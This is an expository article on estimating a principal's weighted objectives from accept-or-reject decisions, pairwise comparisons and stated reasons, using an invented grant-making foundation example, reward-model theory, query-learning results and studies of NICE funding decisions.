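# Inferring a principal's weighted objectives from choices and stated justifications

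## What is being inferred, and from what data?

Most decisions involve more than one consideration. A foundation that funds public projects wants them to do a lot of good, start soon and cost little, but few proposals do well on all three. The decision-maker, or principal, has to give some considerations more weight than others, often without writing down how much more. Inferring a principal's weighted objectives means estimating those weights from the options the principal accepted and rejected, and from any reasons the principal gave.

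The principal is the person or body whose objectives someone else wants to learn and serve. An objective is one respect in which the principal scores an option, such as benefit or speed. Different fields use different terms for these. In multi-criteria decision analysis, which helps people choose among options with competing merits, the principal is the "decision maker" and the objectives are "criteria". In AI research, the principal is a user or annotator, the objectives are "features" and the total score is a "reward". *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a common view that an AI system aligned with a single principal should act to satisfy that person's preferences. The usual methods assume that a utility or reward function can represent those preferences, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues dispute.

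### The acceptance rule

Write an option as a list of scores, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), with one score per objective. The principal gives each objective a weight, w = (w₁, …, wₙ). Multiplying each score by its weight and adding up gives the total score, or weighted sum:

w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The principal accepts the option when the weighted sum w·x is at least the threshold τ. Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco (2023), in *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis*, use the same weighted sum and require the weights to lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The threshold is also standard. *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* (2026) extends it to any number of ordered categories, placing an option in a category when its value is at least that category's minimum but below the next category's. Accepting or rejecting an option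 is the case with two categories.

In an invented example, a foundation scores proposals from 0 to 10 on benefit, speed and low cost, where a high score on low cost means a cheap project. Its weights are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and its threshold for accepting a proposal is 5. Proposal A has scores (8, 4, 2), so its weighted total is 0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.6, and the foundation accepts it.

| Proposal | Benefit | Speed | Low cost | Total (hidden) | Decision |
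|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 2 | 5.6 | accept |
| B | 4 | 8 | 6 | 5.6 | accept |
| C | 2 | 9 | 8 | 5.3 | accept |
| G | 6 | 7 | 1 | 5.3 | accept |
| D | 6 | 3 | 4 | 4.7 | reject |
| E | 3 | 4 | 9 | 4.5 | reject |

The observer sees every column except the totals, and does not know the weights or the threshold. The observer must find weights and a threshold that fit the decisions, although more than one combination fits them here.

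The meaning of a weight depends on the scale used to score its objective. If the foundation had scored benefit from 0 to 100, a weight of 0.05 on benefit would have the same effect as 0.5 does now. Multiplying all the weights and the threshold by the same positive number also leaves the decisions unchanged. For example, weights of (5, 3, 2) with a threshold of 50 produce the same six decisions. Recovering the weights therefore means recovering their proportions, and requiring them to add up to 1 fixes their overall size.

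The set-up makes the strong assumption that the observer knows which objectives the principal uses and agrees with the principal about how each option scores on them. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) make the same assumption in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, where they model a human's reward as unknown weights on known, fixed features. They note that for a language model, these features usually come from the network itself with its last layer removed. Such features have no names like "benefit" or "speed", so a person's stated reason cannot refer directly to one of them.

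In the direct approach, the principal states the model's parameters. Arcidiacono and colleagues think this is too demanding for real problems, because the principal would have to understand the model and know how each parameter affects the results. In the indirect approach, the principal gives example decisions, and the analyst looks for parameters that reproduce them. UTADIS, a widely used indirect method, infers the scoring function and the thresholds together. *Selection of a representative sorting model in a preference disaggregation setting* (Wójcik, Kadziński and Ciomek, 2022) lists applications of UTADIS in credit risk assessment, supplier classification and the prediction of business failure. The method is somewhat more general than a weighted sum, because an extra point on an objective can count for more at one end of the scale than at the other.

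### Predicting decisions and recovering weights

An observer may want to predict the principal's next decision, or to learn how much weight the principal gives each objective. These aims are easy to confuse, but an observer who predicts decisions well may still have the weights wrong.

Suppose that in every proposal the foundation has ever received, the score for speed equalled the score for low cost. An observer who believes the weights are (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), with the weights for speed and low cost swapped, still computes every total correctly and predicts every decision, so those decisions cannot reveal the mistake. If a proposal then arrives with scores (5, 8, 1), its true total is 5.1 and the foundation accepts it, but the observer computes 4.4 and predicts a rejection.

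Wójcik and colleagues compare sixteen procedures for picking one model out of the many that fit a decision maker's examples. They test separately whether each procedure classifies options as the decision maker would and how closely it recovers the decision maker's trade-off weights, total scores and thresholds.

How much accuracy an observer needs depends on the use. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast two uses of comparison data for language models. A public leaderboard that ranks chatbots needs one good estimate per chatbot and has plenty of data. The leaderboard they cite had more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models. A developer who wants to score answers that nobody has judged yet often has only N/2 comparisons for N answers, and has to predict the scores from the answers' features. Sun and colleagues argue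 that the scores only need to be in the right order to pick out the better answer.

If the principal's objective is a weighted sum, ranking every possible pair of options correctly requires the right ratios between the weights. A model can therefore predict choices without recovering those ratios only as long as new options resemble the old ones.

The options a system scores may well stop resembling those compared in the data once it starts searching for high scores. Zhu and colleagues prove that the standard estimate of the weights converges on the true ones as comparisons accumulate, but their measure of error depends on how much the compared options differed in each direction. A large error in the weights barely counts in directions where the options hardly differed. They construct cases in which a system that always picks the option with the highest estimated score falls short of the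 best choice by at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons it has learned from. They propose a pessimistic estimate, which lowers the scores of the kinds of options that the data cover thinly.

### Four kinds of justification

A decision does not reveal the reasons behind it. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone gathering mushrooms. An observer who sees the person choose between two mushrooms learns which one they prefer, but not which of its features made the difference. A chef may care about flavour, while a collector may care about looks. A justification is a reason the principal states for a decision. Four kinds of justification matter here, and they differ in how much the observer has to interpret.

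The principal may name the objective that decided. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, studied this for the driving style of an autonomous car. They showed people two ways of driving through the same scene, asked which they preferred, and then asked which feature was most responsible for the difference. Their model of the answer assumes that people tend to name the objective with the largest weighted difference between the two options. For options x and x′, the probability of naming objective f is

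P(f) = exp(β w_f |x_f − x′_f|) / Σᵢ exp(β wᵢ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|)

where β measures how reliably people find the right answer. Take the foundation's preference for A over D, with β = 1. The scores differ by 2, 1 and 2 points, and the weights turn these into 1.0, 0.3 and 0.4. The foundation then names benefit with a probability of about 49%, low cost with 27% and speed with 24%. There is something odd in this result. D is the cheaper proposal, so low cost speaks against the choice of A, and yet it is a likelier answer than speed, which speaks for it. The formula ignores the direction of each difference. Basu and colleagues mention a stricter alternative that takes the direction into account.

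With a single accepted proposal, there is no second option to compare it with, so it is harder to say what "decided" means. Benefit contributes 2.0 to B's total, speed 2.4 and low cost 1.2. Speed contributes the most, but removing any one of the three would put B below the acceptance threshold of 5, so each was necessary. An observer who hears "we accepted B for its speed" has to choose an interpretation before using the sentence to constrain the weights, and the natural one is that speed contributed the most.

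A stated reason can also be recorded as the strength of a preference. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026), people choose between two clips of a driving game and can say that safety was the reason for their choice. A preference for the first clip might then count as 1 if the reason was that the second was unsafe, and as 0.75 if the reason was an ordinary one. The designers choose these numbers, so part of what the system learns about the importance of safety comes from the designers.

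The principal may instead compare two objectives, saying "benefit matters more to us than low cost". This means w₁ > w₃, and it applies to all proposals. People can make such statements without thinking of numbers. *Qualitative Decision Methods for Multi-Attribute Decision Making* (2015) gives the example of a building designer who ranks energy efficiency and low pollution above cost, without saying by how much or ranking the first two against each other. Such a statement doesn't determine the weights, but it rules out many sets of them. It requires the objectives to be scored on comparable scales, since a weight on a score out of 100 is not comparable with a weight on a score out of 10.

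Highlighting part of the option is more common where the options are texts. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviews 65 datasets in which people explained labels, and defines a highlight as a subset of the input that explains the label. A highlight should be short, and it should be enough to reach the same label without the rest of the input. Some researchers also require it to be comprehensive, meaning that it contains all the supporting evidence. An observer can infer that the unmarked passages gave no support to the decision only if the highlight is comprehensive. If a reviewer at the foundation marks the sentence "the clinic can open in March", the observer still has to work out that it bears on speed.

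Free text can express more than other forms of justification, but it also requires the most interpretation. One example in Wiegreffe and Marasović's review pairs a sentence about a dog running on a race track with the claim that the dog is running around its yard. The annotator explains that a race track is not usually in someone's yard, a fact that appears in neither sentence and so could not have been highlighted. A free-text reason for a grant decision may name an objective, compare two objectives, add a consideration missing from the observer's list, or do several of these in one sentence. The review also has a category for structured explanations, which people write in ordinary language under constraints such as a fixed set of inference rules.

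Whatever its kind, a justification is a statement about a decision, and whether it is a sincere and accurate one is a separate matter.

### Reward models and pairwise comparison

In AI development, a reward model often takes the place of the principal's total score. It is a learned function that scores an AI system's behaviour as a stand-in for human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect judgements from people, fit the reward model to them, and then train the system to produce behaviour that scores well. Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of a course on the method that this single score has to combine helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format and length with the annotator's own psychology and culture. The weights on these factors are implicit in the reward model, and nobody has written them down.

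Most of these judgements are comparisons. An annotator sees two answers and picks the better one. To turn such choices into scores, developers generally use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one option rises with the difference between the two options' scores. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to work by Zermelo in 1929, which Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952. If r(x) is the score of option x, then

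P(x preferred to x′) = exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + exp(r(x′))) = σ(r(x) − r(x′))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the foundation compared proposals in this way, with its totals as scores, it would prefer A (5.6) to D (4.7) with probability σ(0.9), or about 71%. Between A and B, with equal totals, it would be a coin toss.

The foundation's rule had no randomness, so adding it needs some justification. In one explanation, from Sun and colleagues, every answer has a fixed true score, and each annotator adds a personal bias to it and picks whichever answer comes out higher. This gives the Bradley–Terry formula if the differences between biases follow a logistic distribution, and a slightly different formula, Thurstone's model, if they follow a bell curve.

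Now let the score be the principal's own margin over the threshold, r(x) = w·x − τ. In a comparison the threshold appears twice and drops out:

r(x) − r(x′) = (w·x − τ) − (w·x′ − τ) = w·(x − x′)

The remaining model is logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a yes or no from a weighted sum. The inputs are the differences between the two options' scores, and the coefficients are the weights. Sun and colleagues credit this linear version to Springall (1973). For A and D, the input is (2, 1, −2) and the weighted sum is 1.0 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.9, as before.

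A noisy accept-or-reject decision also leads to logistic regression, but on the option itself:

P(accept x) = σ(w·x − τ)

Here nothing cancels, and the threshold stays in as the constant term. With the foundation's numbers, A would pass with a probability of 65% and D with 43%. Those figures look far too close to 50% for a body that applies a firm rule. Multiplying the weights and the threshold by ten changes the probabilities to 99.8% and 5%, and the larger the multiplier, the closer the formula comes to the strict rule. In a noisy model, then, the overall size of the weights, which had no effect on strict decisions, measures how consistently the principal applies them.

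Comparisons and accept-or-reject decisions therefore leave out different information. If the foundation raised its threshold to 5.5, it would turn down C and G, but every comparison between two proposals would come out the same, so no number of comparisons can locate the threshold. Fang and colleagues make the general point that the Bradley–Terry model determines scores only up to an added constant. Accept-or-reject decisions do carry information about the threshold, but not about the order of the options on either side of it. The six proposals form fifteen pairs, and the decisions show which proposal ranks higher only in the eight pairs that contain one accepted and one rejected proposal.

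A system that only has to pick the best of several answers doesn't need the missing constant, but a system that must decide whether any option is good enough to act on does, because that decision depends on the threshold. Lambert notes that some products collect a thumbs up or thumbs down on a single answer. Such a vote is an accept-or-reject decision, so it depends on the user's threshold as well as their weights, and two users with identical weights can vote differently on the same answer.

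## How much do accept and reject decisions alone reveal about the weights?

Every decision rules out some weights, but a few decisions leave a wide range possible, and some ambiguities remain no matter how many decisions the observer sees. The six grant decisions illustrate both problems.

### The consistent set

Treat the three weights and the threshold as four unknown numbers. The foundation accepted proposal A, with scores (8, 4, 2), so

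8w₁ + 4w₂ + 2w₃ ≥ τ

It rejected D, with scores (6, 3, 4), so 6w₁ + 3w₂ + 4w₃ < τ. Each inequality makes a flat cut through the space of possible weights and thresholds. The cut passes through the origin, so it divides the space into two halves, and the decision rules out one of them. The combinations that satisfy every inequality form the consistent set, known in learning theory as the version space.

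The true weights satisfy all six constraints, and so do many others. The table gives the totals under the true weights and two rival sets.

| Proposal | Decision | True weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | Rival weights (0.38, 0.42, 0.20) | Speed-heavy weights (0.10, 0.85, 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | accept | 5.6 | 5.12 | 4.30 |
| B | accept | 5.6 | 6.08 | 7.50 |
| C | accept | 5.3 | 6.14 | 8.25 |
| G | accept | 5.3 | 5.42 | 6.60 |
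| D | reject | 4.7 | 4.34 | 3.35 |
| E | reject | 4.5 | 4.62 | 4.15 |

In each column, every accepted proposal has a higher total than every rejected one, so some threshold reproduces all six decisions. A threshold of 5 works for both the true and the rival weights. The speed-heavy weights need a threshold of about 4.2.

Suppose the weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1, while the threshold can take any value. Comparing each accepted proposal with each rejected one then limits which weights fit the decisions. Benefit can have almost any weight from 0 to 0.60, speed from 0.19 to 1, and low cost from 0 to 0.27. The decisions therefore show that low cost is not the foundation's main concern, but they barely constrain the balance between benefit and speed.

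Knowing the threshold would help. If the foundation had announced that it accepts proposals scoring 5 or more, the weight on benefit would have to lie between 0.25 and 0.57. The acceptances of A, C and G alone would set this range, and the other three decisions would not narrow it further.

A new decision is informative only if members of the consistent set predict different outcomes for it. They all predict that the foundation will accept a proposal scoring 9 on all three objectives, so the observer learns nothing when it does. A proposal with scores (9, 2, 1) is more useful. Its true total is 5.3 and the foundation accepts it, but the rival weights give it 4.46, less than they give the rejected proposal E, so no threshold can make them fit both decisions. Weights of (0.3, 0.7, 0), with a threshold of 4, still fit all seven decisions.

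### What an optimiser does with the wrong weights

The rival weights predict decisions on proposals like the first six as well as the true weights do, but problems arise when someone uses them to design a proposal. Suppose an optimiser, a program that searches for the option with the highest total, can spread 10 points over the three objectives. Each point adds its objective's weight to the total, so the total is highest when all ten go to the objective with the largest weight.

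With the true weights, the optimiser puts everything on benefit, and the result is worth 10 × 0.5 = 5.0 to the foundation. With the rival weights, it puts everything on speed, and the result is worth 10 × 0.3 = 3.0. The rival weights differ from the true ones by only 0.12 on two objectives, but this reverses the order of those objectives, which determines where the optimiser puts everything.

A careful observer might notice that, under the rival weights, the foundation would reject the all-speed plan. The plan scores 4.2, and any threshold that fits those weights lies above 4.62. Under the speed-heavy weights, the foundation would accept the plan, because it scores 8.5 against a threshold of about 4.2.

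### Ambiguities that more decisions cannot remove

Some other sets of weights give the same decisions as the true weights on every option the observer will ever see. Multiplying the weights and the threshold by the same positive number changes no decision, so the weights are identifiable (enough data would determine them) only up to a common scale. This is harmless because an optimiser would make the same choices with the rescaled weights.

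Objectives that always move together, like speed and low cost in the earlier example of matching scores, are a more serious problem. The observer can learn the sum of their weights, but not how that sum is split between them. More generally, if any linear relation holds across all the options, the weights can change in one direction without changing any decision.

A fixed budget is such a relation. If the scores in every proposal add up to 10, the observer can add 0.1 to each weight and 1 to the threshold without changing any decision. The foundation's weights become (0.6, 0.4, 0.3) with a threshold of 6, or about (0.46, 0.31, 0.23) with a threshold of 4.6 after rescaling the weights to add up to 1. *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries* (Teh and Goldberg, 2026) describes the same ambiguity for options that are mixtures with shares adding up to 1,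 and points out that the distance between an option's total and the threshold has no meaning until the analyst fixes a convention for both scale and shift. The shift doesn't change the order of the weights, so an optimiser bound by the same budget still chooses correctly. An optimiser that could buy extra points might not, because it would have to know what a point is worth.

### How many observed decisions are enough?

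Suppose the observer cannot choose the proposals and simply watches them arrive, each drawn independently from the same source. Learning theory has a standard answer for how many decisions the observer needs in order to predict the next ones. Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2017), in *Active classification with comparison queries*, give it as a number of order

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε

Here ε is the share of future decisions that the observer is allowed to get wrong, and δ is the probability of missing that target because the sample is unrepresentative. The VC dimension, d, measures how flexible the family of rules is. It is the largest number of cases that the rules could sort into accepted and rejected in every possible way. For weighted sums with an unknown threshold, d is at most one more than the number of objectives, so it is at most 4 for the foundation. With ε and δ both at 0.05, the expression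 comes to about 140 decisions, times a constant that the formula doesn't specify.

The formula puts no limit on the error in the weights. The observer's rule and the true rule give different decisions only on proposals that fall between their two boundaries, and ε measures how often such proposals arrive. If none arrive, the observer can predict every decision correctly with badly wrong weights. In an extreme case, the foundation receives only copies of the original six proposals. The rival weights then predict every decision correctly, and the all-speed plan remains worth 3.0.

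To estimate the weights, the observer needs many cases, including close calls that vary in all the relevant respects. Such close calls may take a long time to appear if the observer only watches.

### Choosing the questions

An observer who can ask the principal about hypothetical options can search for options they only just accept or reject. Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026) give a procedure for this in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*. They want to find a plan that every member of a group will accept, and they begin by learning each member's acceptance rule from yes-or-no answers.

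The options are lotteries over m alternatives. For example, a company might send 90% of its traffic to a capable but risky AI model and 10% to a safer one. Each member attaches an unknown value to each alternative and accepts a lottery when its expected value reaches an unknown threshold. The expected value is a weighted sum in which the probabilities are the scores and the unknown values are the weights.

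The procedure therefore also works for a foundation that considers ways of spreading 10 points. Suppose the foundation has the usual weights but a lower threshold of 4.

1. The observer asks about each pure option. Ten points on benefit total 5, and the foundation accepts. Ten points on speed total 3 and ten on low cost total 2, and it rejects both. This takes m questions, here three. Had the foundation accepted all three or rejected all three, the observer could stop, because every mixture would get the same answer.

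2. The observer picks a rejected option, here speed, and mixes it with an accepted one, here benefit. Somewhere between all speed and all benefit, the answer changes from no to yes, and it changes only once. The observer tries the midpoint. Five points on each total exactly 4, so the foundation accepts, and the turning point must lie at or below a half. A quarter on benefit totals 3.5, so the foundation rejects, and the turning point must lie above a quarter. Each answer halves the remaining interval.

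3. The search stops when the interval has room for only one possible turning point. Choo and colleagues assume that the values and the threshold, on a scale from 0 to 1, are multiples of some small number ε. (This ε measures precision and has nothing to do with the error rate above.) The turning point is then a fraction with a denominator of at most 1/ε. Two different fractions of this kind are at least ε² apart, so an interval no longer than ε²/2 can hold only one. The foundation's values are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and its threshold is 0.4, so ε is 0.1, and eight questions locate the turning point at 1/2.

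4. The observer then searches between low cost and benefit. Another eight questions put that turning point at 2/3. With more alternatives the observer would run more searches, up to m − 1 in all.

5. The turning points determine the whole boundary. If x₁ and x₃ are the shares of the points that go to benefit and low cost, the foundation accepts exactly when 2x₁ − x₃ ≥ 1.

After 19 questions, the observer has learned that benefit outweighs speed by twice as much as speed outweighs low cost, which matches the true gaps of 0.2 and 0.1. In general the procedure needs m + O((m−1) log(1/ε)) questions, so the number grows slowly as precision increases. Making ε ten times smaller raises the foundation's total from 19 to 33. Choo and colleagues also prove that any correct method needs a number of questions at least proportional to m in the worst case, even for a single person. If values could be any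 real numbers, no finite number of questions could guarantee finding an option acceptable to everyone.

With the foundation's actual threshold of 5, the same procedure reveals very little about the weights. Putting all ten points on benefit now totals exactly 5, and moving any of them elsewhere brings the total below the threshold, so the foundation accepts only that one plan. Teh and Goldberg prove in a companion paper, *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026), that this is a general exception. If every pure option a person accepts sits exactly on the threshold, and the person rejects at least two others, infinitely many boundaries are consistent with the person's answers to every possible question. Here the observer learns that benefit has the largest weight but cannot compare the weights of speed and low cost. Knowing the largest weight is still enough for an optimiser restricted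 to the same 10 points to choose well.

The search may also lose much of its speed if the observer can only ask about proposals already on file and can't invent new ones. Kane and colleagues note that with a single objective, the observer can sort n proposals by score and find the threshold with about log₂ n + 2 questions, or 12 for a thousand proposals. But with two objectives, for some sets of proposals the observer has to ask about essentially every one.

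### Asking for comparisons

The observer can also ask which of two proposals the foundation prefers. This adds information even when the foundation would accept both. Proposal A scores higher than G under the true weights (5.6 to 5.3) but lower under the rival weights (5.12 to 5.42). Asking the foundation to choose between them therefore rules out the rival weights, which were consistent with all six accept and reject decisions.

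Learning that the foundation prefers A to G eliminates many more weights, because it means that 2w₁ + w₃ > 3w₂. Combined with the six original decisions, this puts the weight on benefit between 0.38 and 0.60 and makes it the largest of the three. The optimiser with 10 points to spend will now choose benefit whichever of the remaining sets of weights it uses. The choice of pair matters, though. Asking the foundation to choose between A and D would have taught the observer nothing, because it had already accepted A and rejected D.

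Kane and colleagues study how much comparisons reduce the number of questions needed to classify a whole set of proposals. With two objectives, their method picks 30 proposals at random, asks for a decision on each, and uses comparisons to find the accepted and rejected proposals closest to the boundary. Those two proposals and their neighbours define regions where the decision is certain. Each round has at least an even chance of determining the decisions on half of the remaining proposals, so the number of questions grows only logarithmically with the number of proposals.

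With three or more objectives, this guarantee fails in the worst case. Kane and colleagues construct sets of points for which comparisons barely help. They recover the logarithmic growth if the scores take few digits to write down or if no proposal lies too close to the boundary. Whole-number scores from 0 to 10 meet the first condition, so the worst case should matter little to the foundation.

### When the principal is uncertain or makes mistakes

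So far the foundation has applied its rule perfectly, but a single mistake can leave no weights that fit its decisions. If it had wrongly rejected B, no weights would fit the six decisions, even if negative weights were allowed. In a binary search, a wrong answer discards the half of the interval that contains the true value. Teh and Goldberg regard exact answers as most realistic when an automated test decides, and as an idealisation for human reviewers, who may be unsure near their own boundaries. They extend their main guarantees to answers that flip independently at random.

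The logistic model of noisy decisions allows for random mistakes, which average out with enough data. If the principal's mistakes always go in the same direction, however, they don't average out, and an observer may take them for preferences.

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, study a case in which the observer can make progress all the same. An emergency doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack without knowing for certain that the patient is having one. There are two objectives, avoiding needless treatment and avoiding missed heart attacks. Let c be the weight on the first and 1 − c the weight on the second. If the probability of a heart attack is q, treating has an expected cost of c(1 − q) and not treating has an expected cost of (1 − c)q. The doctor should treat when

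(1 − c)q ≥ c(1 − q), which simplifies to q ≥ c

The probability at which the doctor starts to treat is therefore the weight itself. To find it, the observer needs to see patients whose probabilities lie close to c on both sides. Laidlaw and Russell measure how common these patients are by a density p_c, and prove that

log(2/δ) / (p_c ε)

decisions are enough to estimate c to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the density is 1, and an estimate within 0.05 at 95% confidence takes 74 decisions. If close calls are a tenth as common, it takes about 740. No method can do better by more than a constant factor.

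If every case is clear-cut, the density of close cases is zero, and no amount of data helps to identify the weights. Any official would release a traveller who has a perfectly accurate negative test, so that decision doesn't show how this official weighs freedom against public health. An observer can learn something about those weights from the decision about a traveller with some symptoms and no test.

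Laidlaw and Russell then consider a doctor who makes systematic errors. A doctor in a hurry might look only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the observer knows this, and the doctor makes the best use of those two readings, the same number of decisions is enough, with q recalculated from what the doctor considered. If the observer does not know which information the doctor ignores, the number of decisions grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, and the proof needs an extra smoothness condition. If the observer assumes only that the doctor's decisions are nearly as good as the best ones, the observer cannot determine c exactly, even with unlimited data.

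These results require the observer to know the true probabilities, which Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge is rare in practice. The results also assume that the doctor minimises expected cost and that a correct decision is always better than a wrong one. The inference fails without something like the last assumption, obvious as it sounds.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The observer sees only the behaviour. For any reward function, some planner would produce exactly the behaviour observed, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

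The foundation's decisions, for example, fit a body that values benefit, speed and low cost and chooses sensibly. They are equally consistent with one that dislikes all three and reliably picks what it likes least. They also fit one that wants nothing and follows a fixed routine.

Mindermann and Armstrong find that simplicity doesn't favour the sensible account. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. The perverse account reverses the signs of both, which adds almost nothing to the program, so it is about as simple as the sensible one. The routine-following account is among the simplest of all, because its program only has to list the behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture, based on qualitative arguments, that a realistic account of a human being must be longer, since it has to specify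 how strong each bias is.

They conclude that the observer has to bring in normative assumptions, about what people plausibly want or what counts as a mistake, because observing behaviour cannot supply them. People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about one another's motives and errors. Nobody seriously thinks that a grant-making foundation hates benefit, so that reading is easy to rule out. The choice is harder when both readings are plausible. A foundation that funds a lot of quick projects may value speed, or its board may be impatient in a way that the members would regret on reflection. The decisions are the same in both cases, but an assistant trying to serve the board should treat the two cases differently.

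### The NICE regressions

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommends which treatments the health service in England should fund. Its main measure is the extra cost of a treatment for each quality-adjusted life-year (QALY) it adds, where one QALY is a year in full health. Its stated threshold range is £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. NICE also names other factors it considers relevant, but does not say how much weight each has.

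In *The Influence of Cost‐Effectiveness and Other Factors on Nice Decisions*, Dakin, Devlin and colleagues (2015) tried to infer NICE's weights by modelling all its decisions published by December 2011 as yes-or-no choices. They found that cost per QALY alone correctly predicted 82% of the decisions, and that few other variables were statistically significant. In their most accurate model, the chance of rejection was 25% at £27,000 per QALY, 50% at £40,000 and 75% at £52,000. The cost at which approval and rejection were equally likely varied only a little between models, and Healthcare Economist (2015) quotes a range of £39,000 to £44,000. NICE was also more likely to approve treatments for cancer and musculoskeletal disease.

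NICE therefore appeared to apply a threshold well above the one it stated. But the decisions would look much the same if NICE had kept to its stated range and made exceptions for reasons the model left out. Dakin and colleagues accept that factors that are hard to quantify may explain the gap. The Office of Health Economics lists some that the analysis could not include in *NICE Decisions*, such as disease severity, innovation and the strength of the clinical evidence. If the expensive treatments that NICE approved were mostly for severe diseases, a large weight on severity would show up as a high threshold in a regression that did not measure severity.

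The gradual rise in rejections is ambiguous for the same reason. A body that applied a strict cut-off to cost alone would switch from accepting everything to rejecting everything at a single cost. NICE's probability of rejection instead rose from 25% to 75% over a £25,000 increase in cost. This could happen if committees were inconsistent, or if they were consistent but responded to factors the researchers had not measured.

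Later studies have not settled on a single set of weights. *A comparative analysis of health technology assessment decision-making for cancer drugs* also uses logistic regression, and the significant factor was trial quality. The odds of approval were about 5.4 times as high when the risk of bias was low as when it was high, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 24, so the weight on trial quality could be slight or very large. In a separate analysis of cost alone, treatments above £30,000 per QALY were less likely to be approved than those below £20,000, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

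*NICE decision-making ICER threshold analysis* (Taylor, Batteson and Critchlow, 2025) examined decisions from 2010 to 2024. The ABPI, the drug industry's trade association, says the analysis shows that committees in recent years have increasingly applied thresholds towards the lower end of the £20,000 to £30,000 range. The association commissioned and paid for the work, and its members would gain from a higher threshold. Dakin and colleagues had found no significant change over time, but their data ended in 2011.

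The threshold may vary between appraisals. *Determinants of Willingness to Pay Thresholds in NICE Oncology Technology Appraisals* explains that when a treatment costs more than £20,000 per QALY, NICE chooses the threshold for that appraisal after considering uncertainty, health inequalities and benefits that the QALY calculation misses. A regression that assumes one fixed threshold can then recover only an average of the thresholds that different committees chose for different drugs.

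## When does a stated reason add information that the decision lacks?

Stated reasons might have shown whether NICE's committees were inconsistent or were giving weight to disease severity, which the researchers had not measured. If committees wrote "we accepted this drug because the disease is severe" whenever severity had changed the decision, an analyst could count those sentences to see how often it did. But if a clerk added the sentence to every file that mentioned a severe disease, it would show only that the file mentioned one, not whether severity had affected the committee's decision.

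### A test for added information

Let x be the case, y the decision and J the justification. The observer already knows x and y. The reason adds information about the weights w only if different weights would tend to produce different reasons for the same case and the same decision. Conditional mutual information measures how much it adds:

I(w; J | x, y) = H(w | x, y) − H(w | x, y, J)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities. The first term is the observer's uncertainty about the weights after seeing the case and the decision. The second is the average uncertainty that remains after the observer also hears the reason.

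If someone could write the reason from the case and the decision alone, the two terms are equal and the reason adds nothing. Suppose a clerk at the foundation drafts acceptance letters by naming the objective with the highest score. Proposal G scores 6 on benefit, 7 on speed and 1 on low cost, so the clerk writes that the foundation accepted it for its speed. The clerk would write the same letter whatever the foundation's weights were. An observer who took the letter to mean that speed contributed the most would infer that 7w₂ > 6w₁, which is false for the true weights, and would do worse than an observer who ignored the letter. The same objection applies to reasons that a language model writes from the case and the decision.

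A sincere and accurate reason also adds nothing if earlier decisions already imply it. Suppose the foundation truthfully explains that in proposal A, which scores (8, 4, 2), benefit counted more than low cost. This implies 8w₁ > 2w₃. But the observer already knows a stronger condition, 5w₁ > 7w₃, because the foundation accepted A and rejected E.

To apply the test, the observer needs a model of how the principal produces reasons, for example that people name whatever contributed most. The observer can't infer this model from the decisions. Stating a reason is also behaviour, so the earlier result that behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function applies to it too. The examples here assume that people's reasons report their weights, but whether they do is an empirical question.

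### The justification of proposal G

With a threshold of 5, the foundation accepts G under both the true weights and the rival weights. The totals are close, but the objectives contribute different amounts to each.

| Weights | From benefit | From speed | From low cost | Total for G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 3.0 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 5.3 |
| Rival (0.38, 0.42, 0.20) | 2.28 | 2.94 | 0.20 | 5.42 |

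Now the foundation adds that benefit counted more than speed. This implies 6w₁ > 7w₂, which holds for the true weights (3.0 against 2.1) and fails for the rival ones (2.28 against 2.94). If the observer had considered the two sets equally likely, the decision would not have reduced that one bit of uncertainty, but the reason would remove all of it. If the foundation identified the larger contribution correctly only 80% of the time, the reason would raise the probability of the true weights from 50% to 80% and provide about 0.28 bits of information.

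The reason also rules out many other weights. It raises the lowest possible weight on benefit from 0 to 0.39 and cuts the highest possible weight on speed from 1 to 0.46. If all the sets of weights that fitted the decisions were initially equally likely, the reason would eliminate about 72% of them, and the earlier comparison, in which the foundation said it preferred A to G, about 79%. So a reason for a decision the foundation had already made narrows the weights nearly as much as a well-chosen extra question. Both leave benefit with the largest weight in every remaining set.

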